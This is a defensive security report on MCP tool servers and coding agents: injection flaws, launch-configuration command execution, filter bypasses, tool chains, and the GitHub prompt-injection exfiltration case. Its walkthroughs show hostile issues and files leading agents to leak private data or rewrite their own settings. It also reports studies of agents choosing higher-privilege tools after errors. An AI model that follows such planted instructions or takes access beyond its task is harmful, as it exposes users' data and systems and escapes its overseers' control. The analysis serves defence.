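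This repair doesn't control who may read which ticket, and it doesn't help when a tool accepts a whole query from the model. In some cases that Oliveira and Fiser rejected as false alarms, a scanner had reported that injection would let callers write to a database, although the server already openly allowed this. The remedy in those cases is a database account with fewer permissions.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

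Anthropic maintains mcp-server-git, a reference server that lets an agent work with Git. The security company Cyata found three flaws in it and explains how they combine in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*.

A user could restrict the server to one repository (a folder whose history Git tracks) when starting it. The handlers never checked the path in a call against this restriction, so a caller could work on any repository that the server's process could open (CVE-2025-68145). The fix is the same one that `export_report` needed. According to the advisory as GitLab reproduces it, the fix resolves both paths, including symbolic links, and then checks that the requested path is inside the permitted one.

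The `git_init` tool could turn any folder into a repository (CVE-2025-68143). Together, these two flaws let an attacker turn a folder of private keys into a repository and then use ordinary Git tools to read the keys into the model's context. Anthropic removed `git_init` because the server is meant for existing repositories (OSV, *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations*, 2025).

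CVE-2025-68144 allowed argument injection. `git_diff` passed its argument to Git as a separate item but did not check for a leading dash, so an attacker could supply an option that made Git overwrite a file of the attacker's choice with its output. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), the repaired server rejects arguments that start with a dash and verifies that the argument refers to something that exists in the repository's history.

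To run code, Cyata needed a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's file server or the editor the agent was working in. Git can run a chosen command whenever it prepares a file for saving, and it reads that command from a settings file in the repository. Cyata created a repository, had the agent write such a settings file, and then had it add a file. Each call looked routine, but together they made Git run the command.

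Cyata first reported the path problems on 24 June 2025, and a day later the report was closed as merely informative. After a second report in July showed file overwriting and code execution, Anthropic reopened the case, accepted it in September and published the three CVEs on 17 December. Users need version 2025.12.18 or later. (NVD gives 2025.12.17, but Cyata and GitLab both give the later number.)

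Ratings of the flaws vary. For CVE-2025-68144, The Hacker News (2026) lists 8.1 out of 10 on the older version of the standard scale and 6.4 on the newer one, while NVD shows GitHub's rating of 6.3, or medium. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, call the same flaw critical and describe it as shell injection. However, the code that Cyata published passes the value without a shell, so a developer who only removed shells would have left the flaw in place. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* reports the same missing dash check in three tools of a differently named Git server.

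### When the server sends the dangerous value

Injection can also run in the other direction. mcp-remote is a small program that lets a host connect to remote servers when the host itself supports only local ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine:

1. The user adds the server's address to the host's settings, and mcp-remote connects.
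2. The server asks for a login. mcp-remote requests the details of the login process, which include the address of the login page.
3. The server replies with a specially made address.
4. mcp-remote passes the address to a common software library that opens pages in the user's browser.
5. On Windows, that library puts the address into a command for PowerShell, a Windows shell, which runs the part that the attacker added.

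This involved no model and no tool call. The address had also passed mcp-remote's check that it was a formally valid web address. JFrog found that on Windows even an ordinary web address could carry a command, so limiting mcp-remote to those would not have been enough there, and the address had to be kept out of the shell altogether.

On macOS and Linux the library does not start a shell, so JFrog could launch programs there but had little control over their arguments. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and was fixed in version 0.1.16. Users who connected to a legitimate server without encryption were also at risk, because someone on the same local network could have altered the server's reply. JFrog's formal advisory, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10.

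The same stage of a connection can also expose a client to SSRF. *MCP-38* points out that during a login, clients fetch several addresses that the server supplies, and a malicious server can supply internal ones. A client therefore needs the same checks as the repaired `fetch_page`.

### How VIPER-MCP finds and confirms these flaws

A scanner that searches code for dangerous functions will report many harmless uses of them. To confirm a flaw, a tester must show that an attacker's value can reach the function and, for an agent's tools, that a model can be led to send that value. Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP, a program that tests both.

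VIPER-MCP starts with taint analysis, which treats certain inputs, in this case the parameters of tool handlers, as contaminated and follows them through assignments and function calls. It raises an alert if one reaches a sink (a function that runs commands, opens files or fetches addresses) without passing a recognised safeguard. It lists 93 sinks for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. A second pass finds the function that encloses each alert, to identify which tool an agent would have to call.

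The second phase tries the flaw out on a running copy of the server:

1. A language model writes four differently worded requests that might lead an agent to call the tool with a harmful argument.
2. A real agent, connected to the server, receives each request and decides for itself which tool to call and with what argument.
3. Small monitors attached to the sinks record whether the attacker's value arrives.
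4. A model scores the attempt, and the program rewrites the most promising requests and tries again.

The score for a request is

$$F = S_{\text{tool}} + S_{\text{argument}} - p_{\text{request}} - p_{\text{path}}$$

where $S_{\text{tool}}$ (0 to 10) measures whether the agent chose the right tool and $S_{\text{argument}}$ (0 to 10) measures how far the harmful value got. The two penalties grow by 0.5 each time the program reuses a request or returns to the same path through the code, which stops it from spending all its effort on one idea. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the program rewrites the framing of the request. If the tool was right but the value failed to arrive intact, it changes the value.

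This repetition was necessary because agents do not simply copy what they read. In one test, the agent replaced a harmful path in the request with a normal project number, and the program needed five rounds to get past this. In another, the agent kept escaping the quotation marks that the attack depended on, and the program needed eight rounds to succeed. Because these changes to the arguments can block an attack, a developer learns little about the handler from one failed attempt.

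The choice of agent also made little difference. Sun and colleagues tried five models as the agent, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the requests, the program triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of 130 vulnerable servers, whichever of the five it attacked. With Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned to write them, it triggered flaws in at most two servers, because that model refused the task. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may resist more.

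Sun and colleagues ran the program on 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers. They counted a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the value reached the sink and the test produced a visible effect. Just over half of the flaws with CVE numbers were command injection, about a third were path traversal, and most of the rest were SSRF.

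They also compared VIPER-MCP with two earlier scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 without:

| | Flawed servers missed | Sound servers wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 7.7% | 0% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 63.8% | 43.1% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 73.1% | 24.6% |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because 67 of the 130 flawed servers were included because VIPER-MCP had found them. The ten it missed had flaws it doesn't check for, such as SQL injection, so they must have been among the other 63. It therefore missed about 16% of those, which is still far better than either rival's overall result. Cisco's scanner works mainly from tool descriptions and cannot trace what happens to a parameter inside the code.

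The 106 flaws are a minimum for those repositories. VIPER-MCP excludes tools designed to run commands, and it does not cover database queries or login failures. It also requires the server to start in a test environment, which rules out some servers that depend on outside services.

### How common these flaws are

Shi and colleagues searched NVD and the GitHub pages of 100 servers for vulnerabilities made public by February 2026, and found 53 flaws in 45 servers. Of these, 43 (81%) were injection flaws of the kinds described above or code injection, in which the server runs the attacker's text as part of a program. Another six involved unauthorized access, and four involved DNS rebinding.

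The figure describes the flaws that people reported, which may differ from the flaws that exist. Zhou and colleagues found thousands of servers with no login at all, and hardly any of those could be among 53 reports. The mix of injection flaws also depends on how researchers look for them:

| | Shi and colleagues: 53 disclosed flaws | He and colleagues: 24 disclosed flaws | Oliveira and Fiser: 93 flaws found by review |
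|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands or code | 54.7% | 45.8% | 22.5% |
| Path traversal | 17.0% | 20.8% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 3.8% | none listed | 26% |

He and colleagues built a dataset of MCP flaws disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. They started from 119 records that mentioned MCP, discarded most because the abbreviation has other meanings in computing, and kept 24. Two thirds of these were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. Only 11 of the 24 were in servers, and the rest were in clients and development kits. One client-side flaw was in Orval, which generates code from a web service's published description. A malicious description could insert its own code.

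Oliveira and Fiser used AI agents to search about 19,000 repositories, checked 438 of the reported flaws by hand, and found that 93 were real. SQL injection came first on their list but was rare in the other two lists. One likely reason is that people who find a way to run commands have a strong incentive to report it, while a faulty query in a little-used server attracts less attention. On this evidence, the low share of SQL injection among public reports is little reassurance for a developer whose tool uses a database.

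Their estimate that about 770 repositories contain exploitable flaws is less reliable. They multiplied the number of repositories by the share of sampled reports that proved real, about 4.1%. Multiplying the roughly 15,000 reports they sampled from by the same share gives about 610 flaws, and the number of affected repositories could be lower because a single repository may contain several flaws.

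Estimates of the share of faulty servers differ even more. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran code scanners over 222 Python servers for *MCP-in-SoS* and found at least one recognised weakness in 86% of them. VIPER-MCP's 106 confirmed flaws would amount to fewer than three in every thousand repositories. The true share probably lies between these figures, because the scanners count patterns that may be harmless in context, while VIPER-MCP's count leaves out any flaw the program couldn't demonstrate.

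### Can a better tool description prevent the attack?

Repairing handlers one by one takes time. In the cases Shi and colleagues could examine, a repair changed an average of 204 lines of code, though a few large rewrites could account for much of that. Maintainers took 37 days on average, and 4 of 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable. Shi and colleagues therefore propose changing what the model reads instead of the server's code.

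Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's definition to guess which parameters could be dangerous. It then adds a warning to the tool's description that names the risk and the kinds of request to refuse. Before each call, it also asks the model to reconsider whether the call fits the user's request and whether the arguments look safe, a step they call reflection. They tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 792 attack requests based on the 53 known flaws. The table gives the share of those requests that succeeded at least once:

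| Warning in the description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning about injection | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| Warning about the likely flaw | 9.09% | 0.13% |

With both measures in place, only one request in 792 succeeded. Much of the effect seems to come from making the model more suspicious, rather than from identifying the particular flaw, the explanation that Shi and colleagues emphasise. In the table, a deliberately wrong warning worked nearly as well as the right one, and better than a general warning. Reflection without any warning removed most of the successful attacks.

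A more suspicious model may also refuse legitimate requests. The experiment measured only attacks, not how often the helpdesk agent would refuse to fetch a harmless page or save an ordinary report. The attack requests were also fixed in advance. In VIPER-MCP's experiments, requests often failed at first and succeeded after the program adapted them to the agent's behaviour, which suggests that a test with fixed requests may miss attacks that would work. Nobody has yet run an adaptive attack against SpellSmith's descriptions.

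SpellSmith's warnings also protect only calls that a model makes. A stranger who connects to an open server and sends `tools/call` directly bypasses the model, and the unrepaired handler will run whatever arrives. The warnings could still help a company that depends on somebody else's server and is waiting for a patch, since adding them requires no access to the server's code. A developer who can edit the handler gets more protection from a bound parameter or a path check, which works on every call.

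## Launch settings that run commands on the user's machine

Careful checks in a handler don't help if an attacker can choose which program the host starts. For a local server, the host reads a command from a configuration file and runs it. If the shop installed its helpdesk server on a support worker's laptop, the entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "helpdesk": {
      "command": "npx",
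      "args": ["-y", "example-helpdesk-server@1.4.2"],
      "env": { "HELPDESK_REGION": "eu" }
    }
  }
}
```

The program npx downloads a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and runs it. The option `-y` skips the question of whether to install the package. Under `env` are environment variables, named settings that a program reads when it starts. The host then does the following:

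1. It starts the command as a new process with the user's permissions.
2. It sends the process an MCP message through standard input and waits for a reply.
3. If a valid reply comes back, it asks for the list of tools. Otherwise it reports an error.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how MCP's official libraries run any command they receive, and the host reports an error only after the program has run. A command that deletes files would fail to start a tool server but would still delete the files.

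Anyone who can write this entry can therefore run code on the machine. This is not a problem when only the laptop's owner can write it, since the owner could run the same command anyway. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* (RCE means remote code execution) points out that many tools have to run locally because they need the user's files, Git repositories or browser. Obsidian considers the feature a vulnerability when a less trusted person or file can influence which process starts without a permission check, isolation or explicit approval. MCP Inspector had this flaw because any web page the developer visited could supply the command.

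### What OX Security found

In April 2026, the security company OX Security published the results of more than 30 reports it had made to software projects about this launch step. It had run commands on six live platforms. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists four ways an attacker could supply the command.

The most common route was a web form where users add an MCP server by pasting in a configuration. Many programs for building agents have such a form, and they run the command in the configuration on the machine that hosts them. In Langflow, an attacker could get a token from the auto-login address and use it to add a server with a command of their choice. OX found more than 915 Langflow installations on the public internet.

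Some programs restricted which commands a configuration could contain, but OX bypassed this restriction by using the permitted programs' options. In a third route, text from a website led a coding agent to edit its own configuration. The fourth route was a malicious registry entry. OX got a test entry into 9 of the 11 registries it tried.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes another way to run commands on Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory. Letta's form offered only connections to remote servers, but the code behind it still accepted local ones. OX intercepted the form's request, replaced the remote server with a local command, and ran that command on Letta's production machines. DocsGPT had the same flaw.

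The main products with CVE numbers were these:

| Product | CVE number | How an attacker could supply the command | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Configuration request with a valid key | Fixed |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Web form, after registering an account | Fixed |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Web form without a login, or a malicious web page | No fix listed |
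| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Web form | No fix listed |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Web form without a login | No fix listed |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Web form without a login | No fix listed |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request | No fix listed |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Options of a permitted program | Warning added |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Options of a permitted program | Fixed, then bypassed |
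| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Text that the coding agent read | Fixed, according to Obsidian |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Altered network request | Fixed |

OX's figure of "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances" is an extrapolation, and none of OX's three posts explains the calculation. According to the news article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX found about 7,000 servers on public addresses with this launch method active and scaled the number up. This assumes about 28 unseen instances for each one found, a ratio the article does not justify. Not all of the 7,000 are known to be exploitable, since that depends on whether an outsider can supply the command. Penligent's *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed* also warns against reading the larger figure as a count of servers open to attack from the internet. The six platforms and the individual CVEs are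 much better evidence.

### Who should prevent it

OX argued that the fix belongs in the official libraries, where one change would reach every project built on them. It proposed several versions:

- The library could run only commands from a manifest, a list fixed in advance.
- It could allow only certain programs.
- At the least, it could require developers to set a flag that names the danger before it runs an arbitrary command.

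Anthropic declined, telling OX that the behaviour was expected, that the launch method was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking input. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, LangChain also said that application authors must validate untrusted input, and the makers of FastMCP, a library for building servers, replied that the specification calls for starting a process. Anthropic did revise its security guidance to recommend using such launch adapters "with caution".

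There are reasonable arguments for this position. BDTechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* cites flexibility, since a universal standard can't predict which programs people will want to start. A library also can't detect whether a command came from the laptop's owner or from a stranger's web form, but the application's developer knows. OX replied, as quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them cannot each be expected to find and fix the same problem.

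### Flowise tried to filter the commands

Flowise, an open-source visual editor for building agents, is a useful test of both positions because its developers knew about the risk and tried to control it. In March 2025 they added a feature that let users supply their own MCP launch settings. GitLab's *GHSA-6933-jpx5-q87q* (2025), an advisory published that September, warned that the feature ran commands without a sandbox and that a default installation had no login.

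Flowise then added a filter, which researchers kept getting past:

1. The filter allowed only five programs (node, npx, python, python3 and docker) and blocked special shell characters, suspicious paths and changes to some environment variables. OX used an option of npx that runs a command. Obsidian simply had npx download and run a package that an attacker could have published.
2. Flowise blocked the risky options. Obsidian found that an environment variable could have the same effect as one of them.
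3. In May 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-m99r-2hxc-cp3q* (2026) recorded three more ways around the restrictions, which attackers could combine to run arbitrary commands.
4. Rapid7 lists yet another flaw in versions before 3.1.3, which used different environment variables with Python, or the folder in which node started.

Corgea's *Flowise* explains that the list of forbidden variables kept failing because nobody can name every environment variable that changes how a program runs. Flowise would have to permit only known-safe variables or remove them all. Neither change would have stopped Obsidian's first method, because downloading and running a package is the normal way to start an MCP server, and an attacker's package is launched the same way as an honest developer's.

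The attacker did not always need an account either. Flowise users share their designs, called chatflows, as files. When someone imports one, the editor requests a list of tools from each MCP server in it to fill a menu. For a local server, this means running the command. Obsidian's test file ran code on the Flowise server as soon as the chatflow appeared, before the user had saved or started anything.

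This history weakens Anthropic's position, because Flowise did check its input and that was not enough. It also weakens one of OX's proposals, an allowlist of program names in the official libraries. The list would probably have included npx and python, since so many servers need them, and would have failed in the same way. A manifest would have worked if it fixed the whole command, including the package, its version, the options and the environment. But users could then no longer add their own servers, which was the purpose of the feature.

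OX's warning flag would have done little for Flowise, whose developers already knew the danger, but it might have alerted developers who didn't. Obsidian wanted Flowise to turn local servers off unless an administrator enabled them. Flowise does disable them on its own cloud service, but elsewhere it preferred to block known attacks and keep a feature its users might depend on. Obsidian's proposal seems the better default for software that several people share, because it doesn't depend on recognising a bad command.

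### LiteLLM restricted who could supply them

LiteLLM is a proxy that gives a company's programs access to many language models. Any user with a valid key and permission to create MCP servers could make the proxy run a command (CVE-2026-30623). LiteLLM's founders stress in *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) that people without a key could not exploit the flaw.

LiteLLM's fix, first released in version 1.83.6-nightly, included an allowlist of seven programs. The list has much the same weakness as Flowise's because it includes npx, python and docker. The fix also requires an administrator's role to use two addresses that test a server before saving it, since these ran the supplied command too. This change probably matters more than the allowlist. Administrators can still run commands, but ordinary users can no longer do so through the test addresses.

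The flaw in the test addresses also has its own CVE number, recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026). Attackers have used the flaw, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM*.

### When an agent changes its own settings

A coding agent can usually edit files, including those that store its own settings if it has write access to them. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, kept its MCP configuration in a place where the agent could change it. In OX's demonstration, a developer copied a harmless-looking prompt from a website, but the site served different content when Windsurf's agent fetched the page. The hidden text led the agent to add a new server to its configuration, and Windsurf immediately ran the server's launch command.

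OX found the same weakness in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. Those tools asked the user to approve the edit first, so their makers did not consider the weakness a vulnerability. Obsidian largely agrees, because a user who trusts a project in these tools already lets the project run commands. OX objects that users may approve an edit without knowing what it does.

An approval can also cover more than the user saw. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, trusting a folder once also approved every later change to the files in it, including changes by other contributors. Mindgard reported this in February 2026, and all three vendors closed the reports.

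*Markdown Is the New Executable*, an October 2026 report by the security company Forever Security, describes an attack that began with an AGENTS.md file, a text file in which developers leave instructions for coding agents. Forever found the malicious file in a customer's Downloads folder, where it had led an agent to try to install a known malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation. A web page can save a file to that folder without a click, but David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever could not determine how this one got there.

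The file was aimed at OpenAI's Codex. When Forever's researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, in any project. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that this worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. The file's length and dull tone helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

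The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code. It presented a settings change as a way to connect to a company's internal gateway, but the change sent the agent's requests and the user's login token to a server that an attacker could control. Claude Code made the change about half the time. The two products' rates aren't directly comparable because the files asked for different things.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since the agents follow instruction files by design. But a vendor could let an agent follow a project's instructions without letting it rewrite the settings for the whole computer. Codex already has a partial barrier of this kind. According to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), its sandbox makes the settings folder inside a project read-only but doesn't automatically protect the project's AGENTS.md file.

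### Rules for launch settings

Configuration needs the same review as code. Someone should read any change to the helpdesk's launch entry before the host loads it, and review shared workflows and downloaded project folders the same way. The agent should not be able to write to its own launch settings. On a platform with many users, only administrators should be able to add local servers, and an operator who doesn't need local servers should turn them off. In Flowise, setting `CUSTOM_MCP_PROTOCOL` to `sse` turns them off.

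Before the host starts a server, it should show the user the exact command, with all its arguments and environment variables, and wait for approval. It should ask again if any part changes. A support worker's approval of version 1.4.2 of the helpdesk package does not cover version 1.5, or a different package under the same name. The host should also ask before it tests the connection or requests the list of tools, since either can start the program.

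Finally, the host should start the server in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. Some vendors rejected OX's reports because their products already did so. OX accepted that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but pointed out that an attacker inside one could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

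## Excessive permissions and tools that become dangerous in combination

A sandbox limits what a server can do on the machine where it runs. Many tools also act through an account, such as the helpdesk's database login, and a sandbox doesn't restrict what that account may do. A tool has excessive permissions when it can do more than its task requires. The helpdesk only has to read tickets, so a database account that can also delete customer records has excessive permissions.

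The gap becomes harmful once an attacker controls the agent through text that it reads, because the attacker can then use every tool the agent has loaded. *MCP-38* describes the attacker's gain as the union of all the tools' capabilities.

### Three forms of excess

The first form is a token with broad scopes, which are the named permissions a service attaches to a token. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses GitHub's official MCP server with an older type of token that has the `repo` scope. The agent then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them on any repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues requires only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

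The login process in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can also lead to excessive permissions. If a server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the MCP specification tells the client to request every scope the server publishes, because a general-purpose client can't know which ones it will need. The user is then expected to make the decision on the consent page. The MCP security guide calls publishing every available scope a common mistake, and recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting more when a tool first needs them.

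A server can also inherit the full rights of the user who started it. *MCP-38* mentions a file tool that can read and write a whole home directory even though its task concerns only one project folder. Remote services can have the same problem. According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, every MCP call to its service runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection. The agent therefore can't do anything its user couldn't do. But if a sales manager can download the entire customer list, so can the manager's agent, even when the task is to look up one phone number.

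The third form is a server that exposes more tools than anyone uses. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counted over 90 tools in GitHub's official server, including some that delete files and logs, and found that most hosts gave users no easy way to choose a safe subset. GitHub (2025) described a user who needs only two tools, one for reading files and one for reading proposed changes, but has to load two groups containing 27 tools. Since December 2025, users have been able to select individual tools. Loading three to ten popular tools instead of the default groups also saves money, because it cuts the text that tools add to the model's context by about 60 to 90%.

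### Do agents pick the more powerful tool?

Unneeded permissions matter more because agents sometimes use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete it. When a model tried a lower-privilege tool, the simulation could return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

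Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of the tasks while a lower-privilege one was still untried. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use higher-privilege tools. It began with one in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The benchmark scores a model that uses administrator access immediately the same as one that does so after two connection failures, so GPT-5.2's result mostly reflects the milder fault of escalating after failures.

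Training can make agents less likely to use permissions a task doesn't require, although withholding those permissions is safer. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and reduced its excess-authority errors from 4.56% to 0.79%. They still recommend using permission gates and sandboxing alongside the training.

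### A script that one tool writes and another runs

Even a tool with modest permissions can become dangerous when an agent uses it together with another. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, describe a server with two tools. `execute_command` runs shell commands but refuses any that contain a forbidden word, such as `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files. `write_file` saves text to a file. An attacker can combine them:

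1. The attacker has `write_file` save a script that contains the forbidden command.
2. The attacker has `execute_command` run the script by its file name.
3. The filter checks the text of the command, finds only a file name, and allows it.
4. The script deletes the files.

A reviewer who checked the tools separately could approve both. `write_file` only creates files, and `execute_command` rejects commands containing words on its list. Adding more words to the list wouldn't help, because the filter doesn't check the script's contents. The server's developer could run both tools in a sandbox that lacks permission to delete anything important, so the deletion fails whichever command attempts it.

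Conventional program analysis also misses the problem, because it follows calls from one function to another and neither of these handlers calls the other. The model or the user determines the order of the tool calls at runtime, and the only link between the tools is a file on disk.

Permissions can combine to cause harm even without an attacker. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent is allowed to pay that vendor, and the amount is within its limit, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for.

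### How SCAN-MCP searches for chains

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to find such tool chains, in which a later tool uses what an earlier one produced. It represents a server as a graph. Each tool is a node, and an edge runs from tool A to tool B if A could pass data to B or create a condition that B needs. The data could travel through a file, a database record or a shared setting. SCAN-MCP then looks for short paths

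$$t_1 \to t_2 \to \dots \to t_k, \qquad 2 \le k \le 4$$

in which $t_1$ accepts input that an attacker may control and $t_k$ contains a dangerous sink. No tool may appear twice, and at least one edge must carry data. In the script example, the path is `write_file` → `execute_command`, so $k = 2$.

SCAN-MCP builds and searches the graph in five steps:

1. A language model finds the handler for each tool, and the program checks the match against the source code.
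2. The model lists each tool's sources (where data enters) and sinks.
3. For every ordered pair of tools, the model judges whether the first could feed or enable the second. A server with $n$ tools has $n(n-1)$ such pairs, or 462 for a server with 22 tools.
4. Fixed rules discard every path that doesn't meet the conditions above.
5. For each remaining path, the model drafts a test and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file.

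The model proposes edges between tools based on their names and short summaries, so a reported chain is a hypothesis until someone runs the test on an isolated machine.

### How many chains were real

Zha and colleagues published their results in November 2026, using 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools that they had collected between April and July 2025. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains. After Zha and colleagues grouped similar reports, chains made up 6,848 of 25,511 (about 27%). Both percentages are shares of one program's unconfirmed reports, not the share of servers that an attacker could exploit.

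A manual check of 100 randomly selected servers is better evidence. SCAN-MCP reported 20 chains on these servers, and analysts reproduced 19 of them, on nine servers. When the analysts ran only the last tool of each chain, from the same starting state and with the same privileges, none of the 19 effects appeared, so the harm in these cases depended on the earlier steps.

Nine servers in a hundred is probably an underestimate. When the researchers switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, they confirmed 27 chains in the same sample, though they had to work through 96 reports to find them. (Three of the four other scanners that they tried reported no chains at all.)

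The high confirmation rate may not hold for the whole collection, because servers with 50 or more tools accounted for 31% of its chain reports but none of the 20 in the sample. The analysts also called the tools themselves, so their tests apply directly to a stranger who can connect to a server but don't establish that a model would make the same calls after reading a malicious web page. Sun and colleagues' VIPER-MCP did require a real agent to make the harmful call.

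One confirmed chain combined three tools in a widely used server that lets an agent control a web browser. The agent opens an attacker's site with `browser_navigate`, clicks the site's file-selection button with `browser_click`, and calls `browser_file_upload` with the path of a private file on the user's machine. In the test, the file reached the attacker's address. The vendor at first considered the report outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later it fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles paths.

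Zha and colleagues cite this case as evidence that checking tools one at a time is not enough. The case supports that conclusion less clearly than the script does, because the upload tool accepted any path on the machine, and a reviewer could have recognised that as the mistake in the unrepaired `export_report`. Limiting the upload tool was enough to fix the problem, which suggests that a developer need not change every tool in a chain.

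### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

SCAN-MCP examines one server at a time, but users often connect several. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) counted the servers that had each of three kinds of risky tool: 121 could take in outside text, 149 could access private data, and 89 could send data over the network. Only two servers had all three. Nearly all the servers would therefore pass an individual check for this combination, but a user could still create it by connecting two or three of them.

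*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data by prompt injection: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Simon Willison, a software developer, named this combination the lethal trifecta. The untrusted content brings in the attacker's instructions, and the external communication carries the data out. The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing.

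The ability to send data out is the easiest condition to overlook. Any tool that requests a web address can send data, because the address can contain the stolen text. Loading an image or getting the user to click a link is enough. One tool may also meet two conditions. An email tool, for example, gives the agent access to private messages and exposes it to text from strangers.

According to Willison, vendors whose own products had this problem usually fixed it by blocking the route attackers could use to send data out. No vendor can do the same for tools that a user has combined from several sources.

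These conditions describe data theft, but a hijacked agent can also delete records or make payments without sending private data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by widening two of the conditions. Private data becomes "sensitive systems or private data", and external communication becomes any ability to change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

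### The GitHub case

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the theft with GitHub's official server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, so the researchers filed one with instructions for an agent. The attack then ran as follows:

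1. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, working in Claude Desktop, to look at the public repository's open issues.
2. The agent read the malicious issue and followed its instructions.
3. It read data from the user's private repositories.
4. It put that data into a pull request (a proposed change to a project) in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request contained the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

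Every tool worked as GitHub intended, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server alone. Invariant proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own commercial product could enforce. The rule would have stopped this attack, but it wouldn't stop an agent from copying private data from another connected server, such as one for email, into a public repository.

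GitHub has since added several protections:

- A feature that GitHub (2025) introduced in August blocks passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories. It wouldn't recognise a salary or a travel plan.
- Since December 2025, the server has removed invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. Instructions in plain view remain.
- Lockdown mode, also from December 2025, hides content in public repositories from anyone who lacks permission to change the code. It would have kept the malicious issue from the agent, but users have to turn it on.
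- In January 2026, GitHub (2026) began to hide tools that an older-style token has no permission to use. A token with the full `repo` scope still reveals most of what an attacker would want.

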